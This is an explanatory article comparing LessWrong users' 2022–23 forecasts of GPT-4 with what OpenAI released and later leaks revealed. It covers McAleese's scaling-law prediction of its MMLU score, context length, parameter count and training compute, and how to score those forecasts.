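# LessWrong forecasts of GPT-4 compared with the model OpenAI released in March 2023

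## What forecasters knew before the release and what OpenAI disclosed

GPT-4 is a large language model that OpenAI released on 14 March 2023. In 2022 and early 2023, users of the online forum LessWrong tried to predict what it would be like. The most detailed forecast predicted that it would score about 79% on a broad multiple-choice exam and accept only text. It scored 86.4% and also accepts images. It is much harder to judge how close the forecasters came on its size or the computing used to train it, because OpenAI left those figures out of its technical report.

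LessWrong is a discussion site whose members write about reasoning, prediction and, increasingly, artificial intelligence. Many of them care most about the alignment problem, the question of how to design very capable AI systems to be safe. Members have long posted numerical forecasts publicly and scored them afterward.

### GPT-3 and the terms of the forecasts

The forecasters started from GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in 2020. Like GPT (2018) and GPT-2 (2019), GPT-3 is a Transformer, a neural network design that dates from 2017. It learned by predicting what comes next in passages from an enormous quantity of text. Stephen McAleese, a LessWrong user, collected GPT-3's main figures in *GPT-4 Predictions* (2023), the detailed forecast mentioned above, and they make the vocabulary easier to follow.

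GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, whose count is the usual measure of a model's size. OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. Its training compute, the total arithmetic done in training, was about 3.14 × 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP). McAleese estimated that this would have taken about 165 years on a single V100, the Nvidia chip OpenAI used to train the model, or a month on about 2,000 of them.

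Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over a long text. Perfect prediction would give a loss of zero. McAleese calculated a loss of about 2.0 for GPT-3, which means a typical probability of 13 or 14% on the right token. Researchers have found that loss falls along a smooth curve as parameters, tokens and compute grow, and they call a formula fitted to such a curve a scaling law.

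It is hard to tell from a loss figure what a model is good for, so McAleese also used MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 academic and professional subjects. Random guessing gets 25% of the questions right, GPT-3 got 43.9%, and McAleese's table puts the average human expert at 89.8%.

A model's context window is the number of tokens it can process at once. The original GPT-3 had a window of 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,500 English words, and could not use any part of a longer document that fell outside it.

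### Chronology

- 2021, some time after August: Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, answers questions at an online meetup of about 250 people, most of them from the LessWrong community.
- August 2022: OpenAI finishes training GPT-4. In the same month LessWrong users open two threads, *What's the Least Impressive Thing GPT-4 Won't be Able to Do* and, on 26 August, a companion that asks for the most impressive thing it plausibly could do.
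- December 2022: Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI forecasting, posts a Twitter thread on GPT-4. He estimates that the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 will be about as large as the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3.
- February 2023: McAleese publishes *GPT-4 Predictions*, crediting Barnett's thread as part of the inspiration.
- 14 March 2023: OpenAI releases GPT-4 together with a technical report.
- By 17 March 2023: McAleese publishes a self-assessment, *Retrospective on 'GPT-4 Predictions' After the Release of GPT-4*, and later edits it in response to comments.

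OpenAI finished GPT-4's main training in August 2022, but that date became public only around the release. Robert_AIZI (2023) took it from OpenAI's research statement and included it in *GPT-4*, a summary posted on LessWrong the day after the release. So from late August onward, the forecasters were guessing at a model whose main training was over and whose behaviour OpenAI was already adjusting. In its announcement, quoted by Willison (2023), OpenAI said it had spent six months working to make the model more factual, easier to steer and more reliable at refusing what it should refuse.

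Very little of this reached outsiders. The user who opened the August thread began by admitting that nobody knew the model's architecture, its size or how OpenAI had trained it. The blogger nostalgebraist, writing shortly before the release in *gpt-4 prediction*, declined to give any numbers, arguing that no one could make such forecasts in a way that was "more than trivially informed". The blogger thought the exercise was a form of gambling at best and would mislead people at worst.

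Altman added little information. In a January 2023 interview, which a LessWrong user posted as *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*, he called the GPT-4 rumour mill "a ridiculous thing" and said people were "begging to be disappointed". He was commenting on the hype, since people seemed to expect a fully general artificial intelligence. He gave no facts about the model that forecasters could use, so they went back to relying on the meetup.

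### The notes from Altman's meetup

No recording of the meetup exists. One attendee took notes and posted a summary on LessWrong, and the summary came down at Altman's request, because he had wanted a more off-the-record exchange. An AI news site reported its contents all the same. That article, The Decoder's *OpenAI*, has four points about GPT-4:

- it would be a text-only model like GPT-3, where OpenAI's image generator DALL-E was multimodal, meaning able to handle more than one kind of data;
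- it would probably not be much larger than GPT-3;
- it would need significantly more computing power;
- it would be able to handle more context.

Altman expected the improvement to come mainly from better data, better algorithms and more precise fine-tuning. He also said that GPT-4 was not aiming for the rumoured size of about 100 trillion parameters and that a model that large was a long way off. Andrew Feldman, chief executive of the chip company Cerebras, had given *Wired* that figure for GPT-4 and said he had heard it in conversation with OpenAI.

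The Decoder warned its readers not to treat the notes as an official announcement, and some people who had attended the meetup were harsher. One wrote on LessWrong that the notes badly misrepresented Altman and that some items were flatly wrong. The example was a line saying that GPT-5 might be able to pass the Turing test, which tests whether a machine can pass for a human in conversation. According to this attendee, someone had asked how far off that was, a question the notes left out, and Altman had replied that it was feasible with a lot of effort that OpenAI would rather spend elsewhere. Another attendee listed further differences between the notes and what they remembered, including the date Altman gave for very powerful AI and how firmly he had spoken about its eventual form.

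The note-taker defended the summary, which included a warning that it was not verbatim, was incomplete and might contain errors, along with a request for corrections. Its thirty-odd short lines could not reproduce answers that often ran to several minutes. The note-taker conceded that Altman had hedged his remarks about the far future more than the summary showed.

The corrections that attendees spelled out mostly concerned those longer-range topics, and the argument left the four points about GPT-4 largely unchanged, which is some reason to think the note-taker heard them correctly. But second-hand accounts were already diverging from the notes. In a later LessWrong discussion, one user described GPT-4 as a variant of GPT-3 that OpenAI was simply training for longer. A second user said this matched neither the notes nor their own memory of the event, and asked whether Altman had really said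 it or the first user had inferred it from "more compute" and "not much bigger".

McAleese's forecast relies heavily on the meetup. *GPT-4 Predictions* introduces the points from the meetup with the words "He said", and mentions neither the dispute nor the removal. McAleese expected a text-only model entirely because of these points. They were also the starting point for expecting a longer context window, though McAleese based the specific figure of 8,192 tokens on past GPT models and improvements in chip memory. A separate scaling-law calculation also pointed to a model not far from GPT-3's 175 billion parameters.

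Without relying on information from Altman, the user who opened the August 2022 thread reasoned from the amount of text in existence, about 3.2 trillion tokens. A model trained on all of it, with the most efficient ratio of model size to data, would be about two and a half times as large as Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from the AI company DeepMind, and so about as large as GPT-3. The user concluded that if GPT-4 was any larger, it would have to be multimodal. This argument left open whether GPT-4 would handle images. Anyone who took the meetup notes at face value would have wrongly concluded that it would not.

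The note may still have been accurate. In the comments under Robert_AIZI's summary, gwern, a close observer of OpenAI, worked backwards from the August 2022 date and guessed that the training run had begun only around February 2022. McAleese's estimate of four to seven months of training implies a similar start date. If they are right, Altman was talking in 2021 about a model that OpenAI had not yet started to train, and the company had months to change its plans for images. The forecast was probably weakened as much by the age of its information as by its source, since the remarks were well over a year old by February 2023.

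### What the technical report contains

The release gave forecasters their first official document to check their predictions against. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes in detail what the model can do but gives almost no information about how the company made it.

| Subject | Disclosed | Withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | A Transformer trained to predict the next token | Model size and all further detail |
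| Training data | Publicly available data and licensed data, nearly all from before the end of September 2021 | How OpenAI constructed the dataset |
| Training | Next-token training, then tuning with human feedback | Training method beyond that outline, hardware, training compute |
| Input and output | Text and images in, text out | How the image input works |
| Context window | That it is "limited" | Its length, for which the main text has no figure |
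| Performance | Scores on dozens of human exams and seven standard benchmarks | |

In tuning with human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and further training teaches the model to give more answers like the ones they rated highly. OpenAI had already used the technique on ChatGPT, the chatbot it built on an intermediate model called GPT-3.5.

OpenAI published detailed performance results. GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400 on a simulated bar exam for American lawyers, around the 90th percentile of human test takers. GPT-3.5 had scored 213, around the 10th percentile. On the MMLU benchmark, GPT-4 scored 86.4%, compared with 70.0% for GPT-3.5. OpenAI also reported weak results, such as GPT-4's 2 out of 5 on the Advanced Placement exam in English literature.

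OpenAI gave two reasons for the omissions: "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". In other words, rivals could use the details, and other people might use them dangerously. OpenAI did not say how much weight each reason carried. It acknowledged that withholding details was a loss to science, and said it planned to show more to outside parties who could advise on the trade-off. It also left absolute compute figures off a graph that plots the loss of GPT-4 and several smaller models against training compute. The compute axis is scaled so that GPT-4 equals 1, so readers can see only how much less compute the smaller models used relative to GPT-4.

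LessWrong users disagreed about OpenAI's decision to withhold details of GPT-4. Robert_AIZI complained that OpenAI was "no longer so open". One commenter was delighted, reasoning that secrecy keeps other developers from building on the work. Gwern found the silence hard to interpret. GPT-4 looked to gwern like the obvious follow-up someone might have predicted in May 2020, which seemed too little for almost three years of work by such good researchers. In gwern's view, either the undisclosed details included a major advance or a large project had gone wrong along the way, and readers couldn't tell which from the report.

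### Which forecasts anyone can check

Forecasts about image input and benchmark scores are easy to check against OpenAI's report, and forecasts of the release date can be checked against the release itself. Forecasts of context length are also easy to check, using the documentation for OpenAI's API, its paid service for programmers. As McAleese noted in the *Retrospective*, the documentation lists one version of GPT-4 with a context length of 8,192 tokens and another with 32,768.

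Forecasts of GPT-4's parameters, training tokens, training compute and number of chips can't be checked against official figures, because OpenAI withheld them. McAleese scored some of these forecasts using outside estimates. *GPT 4*, a page on the independent site LifeArchitect.ai, lists 1.76 trillion parameters, for example. OpenAI has confirmed none of these estimates, so a score based on them is only as reliable as they are. McAleese's forecast of GPT-4's loss is also hard to score, because it was for ordinary text and OpenAI reported only the loss for predicting its own internal computer code.

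Most of the predictions in the August 2022 thread were about particular abilities, such as whether GPT-4 could multiply two five-digit numbers or spell a sentence backwards. Exam results couldn't settle these, so users of the thread tried the problems themselves, first on Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on GPT-4, and then on GPT-4 itself. McAleese's prediction that people would be unable to tell GPT-4's writing from a human's was harder to test. A proper test would show a group of judges both kinds of text and count how often they guessed right. There seemed to be no such test of GPT-4 when McAleese wrote the *Retrospective*, which judged the two indistinguishable on the basis of personal experience.

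## How McAleese predicted GPT-4's test score from scaling laws

McAleese estimated GPT-4's training compute from the number of chips OpenAI probably had, then used the compute to estimate the model's size and the amount of training data. McAleese used those two estimates to predict the model's loss, and the loss to predict the percentage of MMLU questions it would answer correctly. An error at any step would carry through to the predicted score.

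### From chips to loss

McAleese assumed that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on A100s, the Nvidia graphics processors that succeeded the V100. In May 2020 Microsoft had announced a supercomputer built exclusively for OpenAI with 10,000 graphics processors, which McAleese supposed, without confirmation, were A100s. Microsoft's work on a large language model suggested that an A100 delivers up to about 160 trillion FLOP per second (160 TFLOP/s) in practice. *GPT-4 Predictions* assumes 2,000 to 15,000 of these chips running for one to six months.

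McAleese entered those ranges into Squiggle, a tool for calculating with uncertain quantities, which treats each range as 90% likely to contain the true value. The median result was 5.63 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 18 times GPT-3's training compute, and half of the results fell between 3.2 and 9.7 × 10²⁴. About 5,500 chips would take two and a half months to do the median amount of computation.

To split a compute budget between model size and training data, McAleese turned to the research behind DeepMind's Chinchilla. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models and concluded that a developer who doubles a model's parameters should also double its training tokens. They tested this by training Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model. Chinchilla had a quarter of Gopher's parameters and more than four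 times its data, and it scored over 7 points higher on MMLU. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) traces the rule to the fitted exponents. Loss falls at nearly the same rate with more tokens as with more parameters, so the best ratio of tokens to parameters barely changes as the compute budget grows.

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best split between parameters and training tokens in three ways, and McAleese averaged the three tables. The median compute fell between the rows for 175 billion and 280 billion parameters, and McAleese guessed about 200 billion. Training takes roughly six FLOP per parameter per token, and a commenter pointed out that several rows didn't fit this rule. McAleese corrected the table, but the 175-billion row still looks wrong, because it shows less than half the compute that the rule implies. With that row corrected, the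 same compute would correspond to about 160 billion parameters.

McAleese calculated the loss for a model with 175 billion parameters, the same number as GPT-3, trained on 4 trillion tokens. Training such a model would take about 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a quarter less than the median estimate. Using the remaining compute to train on more data would have raised the final forecast by about two points.

The formula for the loss L also comes from Hoffmann and colleagues:

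L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain for an ideal model with unlimited data, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the extra loss from limited training. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, which give:

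- GPT-3 (175 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens): 1.69 + 0.061 + 0.251 = 2.002
- GPT-4 as McAleese imagined it (175 billion parameters, 4 trillion tokens): 1.69 + 0.061 + 0.122 = 1.873

The whole of the predicted improvement therefore came from the extra training data.

### From loss to a test score

To convert a loss into an MMLU score, McAleese calculated the losses of five existing models with the same formula and fitted a straight line relating those losses to the models' scores. GPT-J has 6 billion parameters, and Google's PaLM has 540 billion. The last column gives each model's predicted score from a standard least-squares fit.

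| Model | Calculated loss | Actual MMLU score | Score on the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 2.134 | 27.3% | 25.9% |
| GPT-3 | 2.002 | 43.9% | 52.6% |
| Gopher | 1.993 | 60.0% | 54.4% |
| Chinchilla | 1.934 | 67.6% | 66.6% |
| PaLM | 1.924 | 69.3% | 68.5% |
| GPT-4 (forecast) | 1.873 | | 78.9% |

The score rises by about 2 points for every 0.01 that the loss falls, so small errors in the loss change the predicted score a lot. The line must also fail at low losses, because it reaches 100% at a loss of about 1.77 and 116% at 1.69, the lowest loss the formula allows. One commenter used a steeper line than the table supports and calculated that a model with 530 billion parameters, trained on 8.5 trillion tokens, should get every question right. The line from the table predicts about 87% for that model.

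The fit is also loose. GPT-3 and Gopher have almost the same calculated loss, yet Gopher scored 16 points higher. The formula includes only model size and token count, so it leaves out differences such as the quality of the training text. With five data points scattered like this, the standard error for a new model at GPT-4's predicted loss is about 8 points, a margin that McAleese did not give.

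GPT-J's score is also doubtful evidence of how a capable model improves, because 27.3% is barely above the 25% expected from guessing. McAleese later cited a paper from the AI company Anthropic which found that the MMLU scores of GPT-3-type models rise very slowly below 10 billion parameters and faster above that. Without GPT-J, the line is steeper and predicts about 83% for GPT-4.

McAleese also used the calculated losses to predict whether people could tell GPT-4's writing from a human's. OpenAI had published figures on how often people spotted text by GPT-3 and smaller versions of it. A line through those figures suggested that people would do no better than chance at spotting GPT-4's text.

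### The forecast against the result

GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU, 7.5 points above the 78.9% forecast in *GPT-4 Predictions*. The *Retrospective* gives the forecast as 79.4%. An edit seems to have introduced the difference. McAleese first put the relative error at 8.7%, which matches a forecast of 78.9%, and later changed it to 8.1%, which matches 79.4%. Rounding may be the cause, since rounding the loss to 1.87 before applying the line gives 79.5%. People arguing over how to score the forecast used 79.4%.

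McAleese's 8.1% error is the 7-point gap between the predicted and true scores, divided by the true score of 86.4. The *Retrospective* called the prediction "fairly accurate", but a commenter objected that it is better to count wrong answers when a model approaches 100%. McAleese had predicted that GPT-4 would get 20.6% of the questions wrong, about one and a half times the actual 13.6%.

McAleese replied that nobody could have known beforehand that the score would be so close to 100%, since GPT-3 had scored 43.9%, and that the aim was to measure how far the result was from the line. Another commenter gave the example of a 91% forecast and a 99% result, where the percent error is only about 8% but the forecast implies nine times as many mistakes as the model made. McAleese answered that two students with those marks would both get an A. The commenter responded that in air travel, the difference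 between 99% and 99.99999% of flights landing safely is enormous.

The second commenter also recommended log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. GPT-4 got 6.35 questions right for every one it got wrong, and the forecast implied 3.85, so the gap in log-odds is 0.50. The gap in the example of 91% and 99% is 2.28.

As simple baselines, the table treats two earlier models' MMLU scores as if they were forecasts. The best score before GPT-4 was 75.2%, from a version of PaLM with extra training, and McAleese knew of it. GPT-3.5 scored 70.0%, but as far as McAleese knew, OpenAI first published that figure in the *GPT-4 Technical Report*.

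| Forecast | Percent error | Wrong answers, relative to GPT-4's | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| McAleese, 79.4% | 8.1% | 1.5 times | 0.50 |
| Same as the old record, 75.2% | 13.0% | 1.8 times | 0.74 |
| Same as GPT-3.5, 70.0% | 19.0% | 2.2 times | 1.00 |

McAleese did better than both on every measure. In *gpt-4 prediction*, nostalgebraist had doubted that numerical forecasts could be more than trivially informed. McAleese's forecast was more accurate than the trivial guess that GPT-4 would match the record, but it was still too low. McAleese expected GPT-4 to beat the record by about 4 points, and it did so by 11.2.

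The line predicts points, so the gap in points is the natural way to test it. Percent error adds little, and it depends on which answers are counted. The same forecast is 8% off in right answers and 51% off in wrong ones. The ratio of predicted to actual wrong answers matters most to someone who has to find and correct the mistakes. Log-odds give a gap of the same size for right and wrong answers, and they can't imply a score above 100%, so they suit comparisons between forecasts at different levels of difficulty. However, they don't account for the quarter of the questions that a model can get right by guessing.

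### Why the forecast came out low

McAleese suggested that the forecast was too low because it assumed no significant algorithmic advances. Before the release, a commenter had pointed to one such advance, UL2, a mixture of training objectives that Google researchers used to roughly halve the amount of training PaLM needed.

Another possible explanation is that McAleese's method worked and only the compute estimate was wrong. The research group Epoch AI put GPT-4's training compute at about 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly four times McAleese's median. If the extra compute goes equally into model size and data, the formula gives a loss of about 1.83 and the line gives a predicted score of 87%, almost exactly the true score.

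Later work on the formula undermines that reading. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered the data for 240 of DeepMind's models by reading the position and colour of each point in a published graph, then fitted the formula again. The published constants matched the data badly because DeepMind's fitting program had stopped too early and the results were rounded in the paper. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 makes the third term of the formula about 13% too large at 100 billion tokens.

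The new fit has a higher minimum loss, 1.82, and a data term that shrinks faster as data increases. With this fit, McAleese's inputs give a loss of 1.93, and a new line through the same five models predicts 73% for GPT-4, which is below the old record. Using Epoch AI's compute figure as well raises the prediction to about 79%, close to McAleese's original forecast. Some of that forecast's accuracy therefore came from faulty constants, and more compute alone no longer explains its error. The new constants do eliminate the impossible scores, since the new line predicts 98% at the minimum loss.

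Even a well-fitted formula may be inaccurate for models as large as GPT-4. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted theirs to models of up to about 16 billion parameters, and McAleese applied it to a model more than ten times as large. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula predicted the loss of larger models from smaller ones less accurately as the gap in compute grew.

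### The context window and the size of the step

GPT-2 had a context window of 1,024 tokens. The figure doubled with GPT-3 and again with the newer GPT-3.5 models, and McAleese forecast another doubling, to 8,192. That was right for the smaller version of GPT-4, but the larger one has 32,768, so the *Retrospective* reasonably calls the prediction partially correct. Before the release, commenters had given McAleese two reasons to go higher. One OpenAI model already accepted about 8,000 tokens, and a rumour on Twitter, supposedly from a leaked document, suggested a window of at least 32,000.

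McAleese had reasoned that long context windows require a lot of compute. A Transformer compares each token with the others in the window, and in the standard design the compute needed for this grows with the square of the window's length. In the comments under Robert_AIZI's summary, the user p.b. replied that these comparisons are only part of the computation. In an openly released model of GPT-3's size, other layers apparently used 80% of the compute. p.b. also thought OpenAI had almost certainly trained GPT-4 on short windows and adapted one version to the longer window afterwards, which would avoid most of the extra compute.

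McAleese also predicted that the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would be smaller than the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3. GPT-3 used about 200 times as much compute as GPT-2, but McAleese expected GPT-4 to use only about 20 times as much as GPT-3. The calculated loss fell by 0.58 between GPT-2 and GPT-3, and McAleese expected it to fall by only another 0.13 with GPT-4. *GPT-4 Predictions* said that GPT-4 could still seem just as impressive if new abilities appeared suddenly or if its writing became as good as a person's.

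Barnett had expected the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 to be about as large as the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3. His Twitter thread, which he called "relatively informed" speculation by an outsider, also looked at hardware, including the supercomputers of GPT-3's time and the peak speed of the V100. After GPT-4's release, the LessWrong user hold_my_fish thought the two steps were similar in size, or the later one perhaps smaller, but said there was too little information to judge Barnett's estimate. The user added that the later step had taken three years and the earlier one only one, so if the steps were similar in size, progress had slowed to about a third of its former speed.

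Whether the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was smaller than the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 depends on the measure, as hold_my_fish also said. Someone who cared mainly about the bar exam would see progress speeding up, because GPT-4 did much better on it than GPT-3.5. The MMLU scores are also evidence against McAleese's prediction of a smaller step. GPT-3 scored 43.9%, so even if GPT-2 could only guess, GPT-3 improved on it by at most about 19 points, while GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 by 42.5. McAleese's forecast for GPT-4 implied a 35-point improvement. The prediction of a smaller step makes sense only for loss, and OpenAI has not published the loss needed to test it.

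### OpenAI's own advance predictions

OpenAI also predicted some of GPT-4's results in advance. Shortly after training began, it forecast the model's final loss on the company's internal code, which was not in the training data. It fitted the curve L(C) = aC^b + c, where C is training compute, to the losses of smaller models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* says the curve predicted the final loss "with high accuracy" and shows the result on a graph.

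OpenAI's other forecast was for HumanEval, a set of programming problems that a model solves by writing short Python functions. OpenAI used models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and recorded its predictions before GPT-4's training finished. It assumed that the average logarithm of the pass rate, the share of attempts that succeed, approaches zero along a smooth curve as compute grows. A logarithm of zero means a pass rate of 100%, so unlike McAleese's line, this curve can't produce impossible scores.

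OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the others into six groups by difficulty. The prediction was very accurate for the third-easiest group, which the report's graph shows, and nearly as accurate for most of the others, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. Leaving out the hardest problems also limits the result, because a new model's abilities would be most surprising on problems that small models almost never solve. The method can't predict performance on those problems because the small models' pass rates are too low to measure.

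OpenAI had big advantages over McAleese because it knew how much compute it was using and could train small models in the same way as the large one. McAleese had to guess the inputs and combine results from several companies' models. The *Retrospective* says OpenAI's predictions were probably more accurate, but they don't overlap with McAleese's. OpenAI reported no advance prediction for MMLU, and McAleese made none for HumanEval.

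The *Retrospective* tries to check McAleese's figure of 1.873 against the code loss, but it converts the units incorrectly. McAleese read about 1.2 bits per word from OpenAI's graph and converted this to 1.73 nats, the unit of the Chinchilla formula. A bit is about 0.69 nats, so 1.2 bits is 0.83 nats.

The correct figure can't be used to check McAleese's prediction either, because it is a loss on code. Code follows strict rules and repeats itself, so a model can usually predict it better than ordinary prose, and the loss on prose can't be worked out from the loss on code. Loss also depends on the unit of text, because a whole word is harder to predict than a fragment of one. The Chinchilla constants were fitted to DeepMind's text, split into DeepMind's tokens. To test McAleese's number, someone would have to measure GPT-4's loss on similar text and convert the result to the same unit.

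McAleese was unsure of GPT-4's true loss and assumed it was 1.85, a figure estimated from GPT-4's MMLU score using the line relating loss to score. Its closeness to the predicted 1.87 is therefore not independent evidence that the loss forecast was right.

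## Forecasts of size, training compute, image input and release date

McAleese based the predicted test score on guesses that GPT-4 had 175 to 200 billion parameters and was trained on 4 trillion tokens with 5.63 × 10²⁴ FLOP of compute. OpenAI withheld the official values. The best substitutes are a leak from July 2023 and an estimate by Epoch AI, and the estimate seems to be based at least partly on the leak.

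### Size

The user who opened the August 2022 thread argued that GPT-4 would be about the size of GPT-3 unless it was multimodal, based on a supply of about 3.2 trillion tokens of text. In *GPT-4 Predictions*, McAleese estimated a similar size from compute. After the release, McAleese made a new estimate of 300 to 500 billion parameters, based on an estimate of the training compute and a loss inferred from GPT-4's MMLU score.

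The rumours were all much higher. LifeArchitect.ai quotes the news site Semafor, which reported on 24 March 2023, ten days after the release, that GPT-4 had 1 trillion parameters. In June George Hotz, founder of the self-driving company Comma.ai, said that GPT-4 combined eight models of 220 billion parameters each, or 1.76 trillion in total. The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023) recounts that Soumith Chintala, a co-founder of the machine-learning library PyTorch, replied "i might have heard the same".

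On 10 July, Patel and Wong (2023) published the fullest account of the model's design, *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, for paying subscribers of the newsletter SemiAnalysis. They attributed the information to "many sources". A Twitter user posted the details and later deleted the post, but LifeArchitect.ai kept a copy.

According to this leak, GPT-4 is a mixture of experts. A dense Transformer such as GPT-3 uses every parameter to process every token. A mixture of experts splits part of the network into separate blocks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. The leak lists 16 experts of about 111 billion parameters each, plus about 55 billion parameters that all tokens share, for a total of about 1.8 trillion. Each token passes through two experts and the shared part, which together have about 280 billion parameters.

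Hotz's total is almost the same, and each of the 220-billion-parameter models he described is about the size of two of the leaked experts combined. The two accounts may be versions of the same information, in which case their agreement adds little evidence that either is correct.

Patel and Wong also gave a technical reason for expecting this design. A dense model has to read all of its parameters from memory to produce each token, and they calculated that eight of Nvidia's H100 chips could not do this fast enough for a model with a trillion parameters. OpenAI was serving GPT-4 at human reading speed on older A100s, for as little as $0.06 per 1,000 tokens. A model with more than a trillion parameters would therefore need to leave most of them idle for each token. This doesn't establish that GPT-4 is that large, since a dense model of a few hundred billion parameters would also have been easier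 to serve.

If the leak is right, McAleese's guess of 175 billion parameters was too low by a factor of 10 for the total count and 1.6 for the active count. The 200 billion guess was too low by factors of 9 and 1.4. The later range of 300 to 500 billion was slightly too high for the active count and far too low for the total.

McAleese had predicted a dense model, in which the total and active parameter counts are the same, so his forecast came close to GPT-4's active count partly by luck. The comparison is still useful because active parameters determine the compute needed per token. Total parameters are a better guide to how much a model can remember. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, asked models of known size about obscure facts and found that for mixtures of experts, total parameters explained 67% of the variation in scores, while active parameters explained 41%. Altman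 reportedly said that GPT-4 would not be much larger than GPT-3, which was roughly right for active parameters but badly wrong for the total.

The conclusion of the August argument holds up better than its reasoning. GPT-4 is larger than GPT-3 on either count, and it accepts images, as the user said a larger model would have to. But the leak describes training on 13 trillion tokens of text and code before any training on images. That total includes repeats, because OpenAI used text twice and code four times, so at most 6.5 trillion of the tokens were different. Text had therefore not run out where the user thought it would, and developers could also reuse it.

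### Whether anyone has confirmed the leak

Two LessWrong commenters expected OpenAI's secrecy to fail quickly. The day after the release, one said they would be very surprised if the details stayed secret for more than a week, and suggested that OpenAI might plant false leaks. Another thought it unlikely that most of the details would still be hidden after about three months. Semafor's single number came ten days after the release, Hotz's description after 14 weeks and the detailed leak after 17 weeks, so the second commenter's estimate was only a few weeks too early.

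Others in the discussion distinguished a leak from knowledge. One argued that a company would not spend a billion dollars copying OpenAI's methods based on an informed guess, but that exact formulas and a list of failed experiments might save a competitor months or years. By that standard, OpenAI has kept its methods secret better than the dates suggest.

AIwire's *The Generative AI Future Is Now, Nvidia’s Huang Says* (2024) reported that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told an audience in March 2024 that GPT-4 had about 1.8 trillion parameters and had needed several trillion tokens to train. Huang may have had direct knowledge because Nvidia supplied the chips, or he may have been repeating a number that was already well known.

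OpenAI does not appear to have published GPT-4's parameter count as of late 2026. Li wrote in April 2026 that companies with closed models do not disclose parameter counts, and an August story from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *OpenAI曝光GPT-6！传10万亿参数，8月强行发布* (2026), still described the 1.8 trillion figure as industry speculation. GPT-4's size is therefore unresolved, though the evidence suggests a total well above 200 billion parameters.

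Li's method could provide a check on GPT-4's size that doesn't rely on leaks. It estimates a model's size from how many obscure facts it gets right, and the true size should be within a factor of about three of the estimate 90% of the time. That would be just precise enough to distinguish 175 billion parameters from 1.8 trillion.

### Training compute

Epoch AI now lists GPT-4's training compute as 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, slightly below the 2.2 × 10²⁵ that McAleese cited after the release. Epoch's figure is 3.7 times McAleese's median forecast.

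McAleese's forecast of training compute was a distribution with published quartiles of 3.2 × 10²⁴ and 9.7 × 10²⁴. The ranges of 2,000 to 15,000 chips and one to six months reproduce those quartiles if they are read as 90% intervals of lognormal distributions. The 90% interval for compute is then about 1.4 × 10²⁴ to 2.1 × 10²⁵. Epoch AI's figure is at the upper end of that interval, so the forecast gave about a 5% chance to a number that high. The central estimate was much too low, and the interval was only just wide enough to include Epoch AI's figure.

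The leak shows which guesses caused the error. The first column of numbers in this table uses McAleese's medians where the forecast was a range.

| Quantity | McAleese's forecast | Leak | Leak divided by forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 175 billion | 1.8 trillion | 10 |
| Active parameters | 175 billion | 280 billion | 1.6 |
| Training tokens | 4 trillion | 13 trillion, with repeats | 3.3 |
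| A100 chips | 5,500 | 25,000 | 4.6 |
| Training time | 73 days | 90 to 100 days | 1.3 |
| Speed per chip | 160 TFLOP/s | 100 to 112 TFLOP/s | 0.7 |
| Training compute | 5.63 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 2.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 3.8 |

Nearly all of the error comes from the number of chips. A figure of 25,000 is far outside McAleese's range, at about the 99th percentile. McAleese also overestimated speed, which offset part of the error. According to the leak, speed was low because frequent failures forced OpenAI to restart training from saved copies.

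Commenters had warned McAleese before the release that the forecast might assume too few processors. One said people often assumed that Microsoft's 10,000-processor supercomputer of May 2020 had trained GPT-3, so OpenAI might have had more than 15,000 processors by the time of GPT-4. Another cited OpenAI staff who had said the cluster had grown a lot since then, and a Morgan Stanley report that GPT-5 was training on 25,000 processors. This commenter thought 17,500 was plausible for GPT-4, the midpoint of 10,000 and 25,000. McAleese agreed after the release and guessed that the compute forecast was too low by a factor of about two.

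McAleese also concluded that the predicted training time of one to six months had been too short, because GPT-3.5 finished training in early 2022 and GPT-4 in August, which seemed to leave four to seven months. This was probably too self-critical, since the run took about three months according to the leak, which is within the original range.

#### Does Epoch AI's estimate depend on the leak?

The leak's numbers are consistent with each other. Training 280 billion active parameters on 13 trillion tokens, at six FLOP per parameter per token, takes 2.18 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and 25,000 chips running for 95 days at the stated efficiency would perform almost exactly that many. The numbers were therefore not made up carelessly, but anyone who knew some of them could have calculated the rest.

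Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4 adds little support because it relies on second-hand reporting. According to *Estimation*, a guide to Epoch AI's database, that reporting covered the length of training and the hardware. The guide gives GPT-4 as an example of a "speculative" estimate, a category with a 90% interval that extends by a factor of about 31 in either direction. An interval that wide would easily include McAleese's median.

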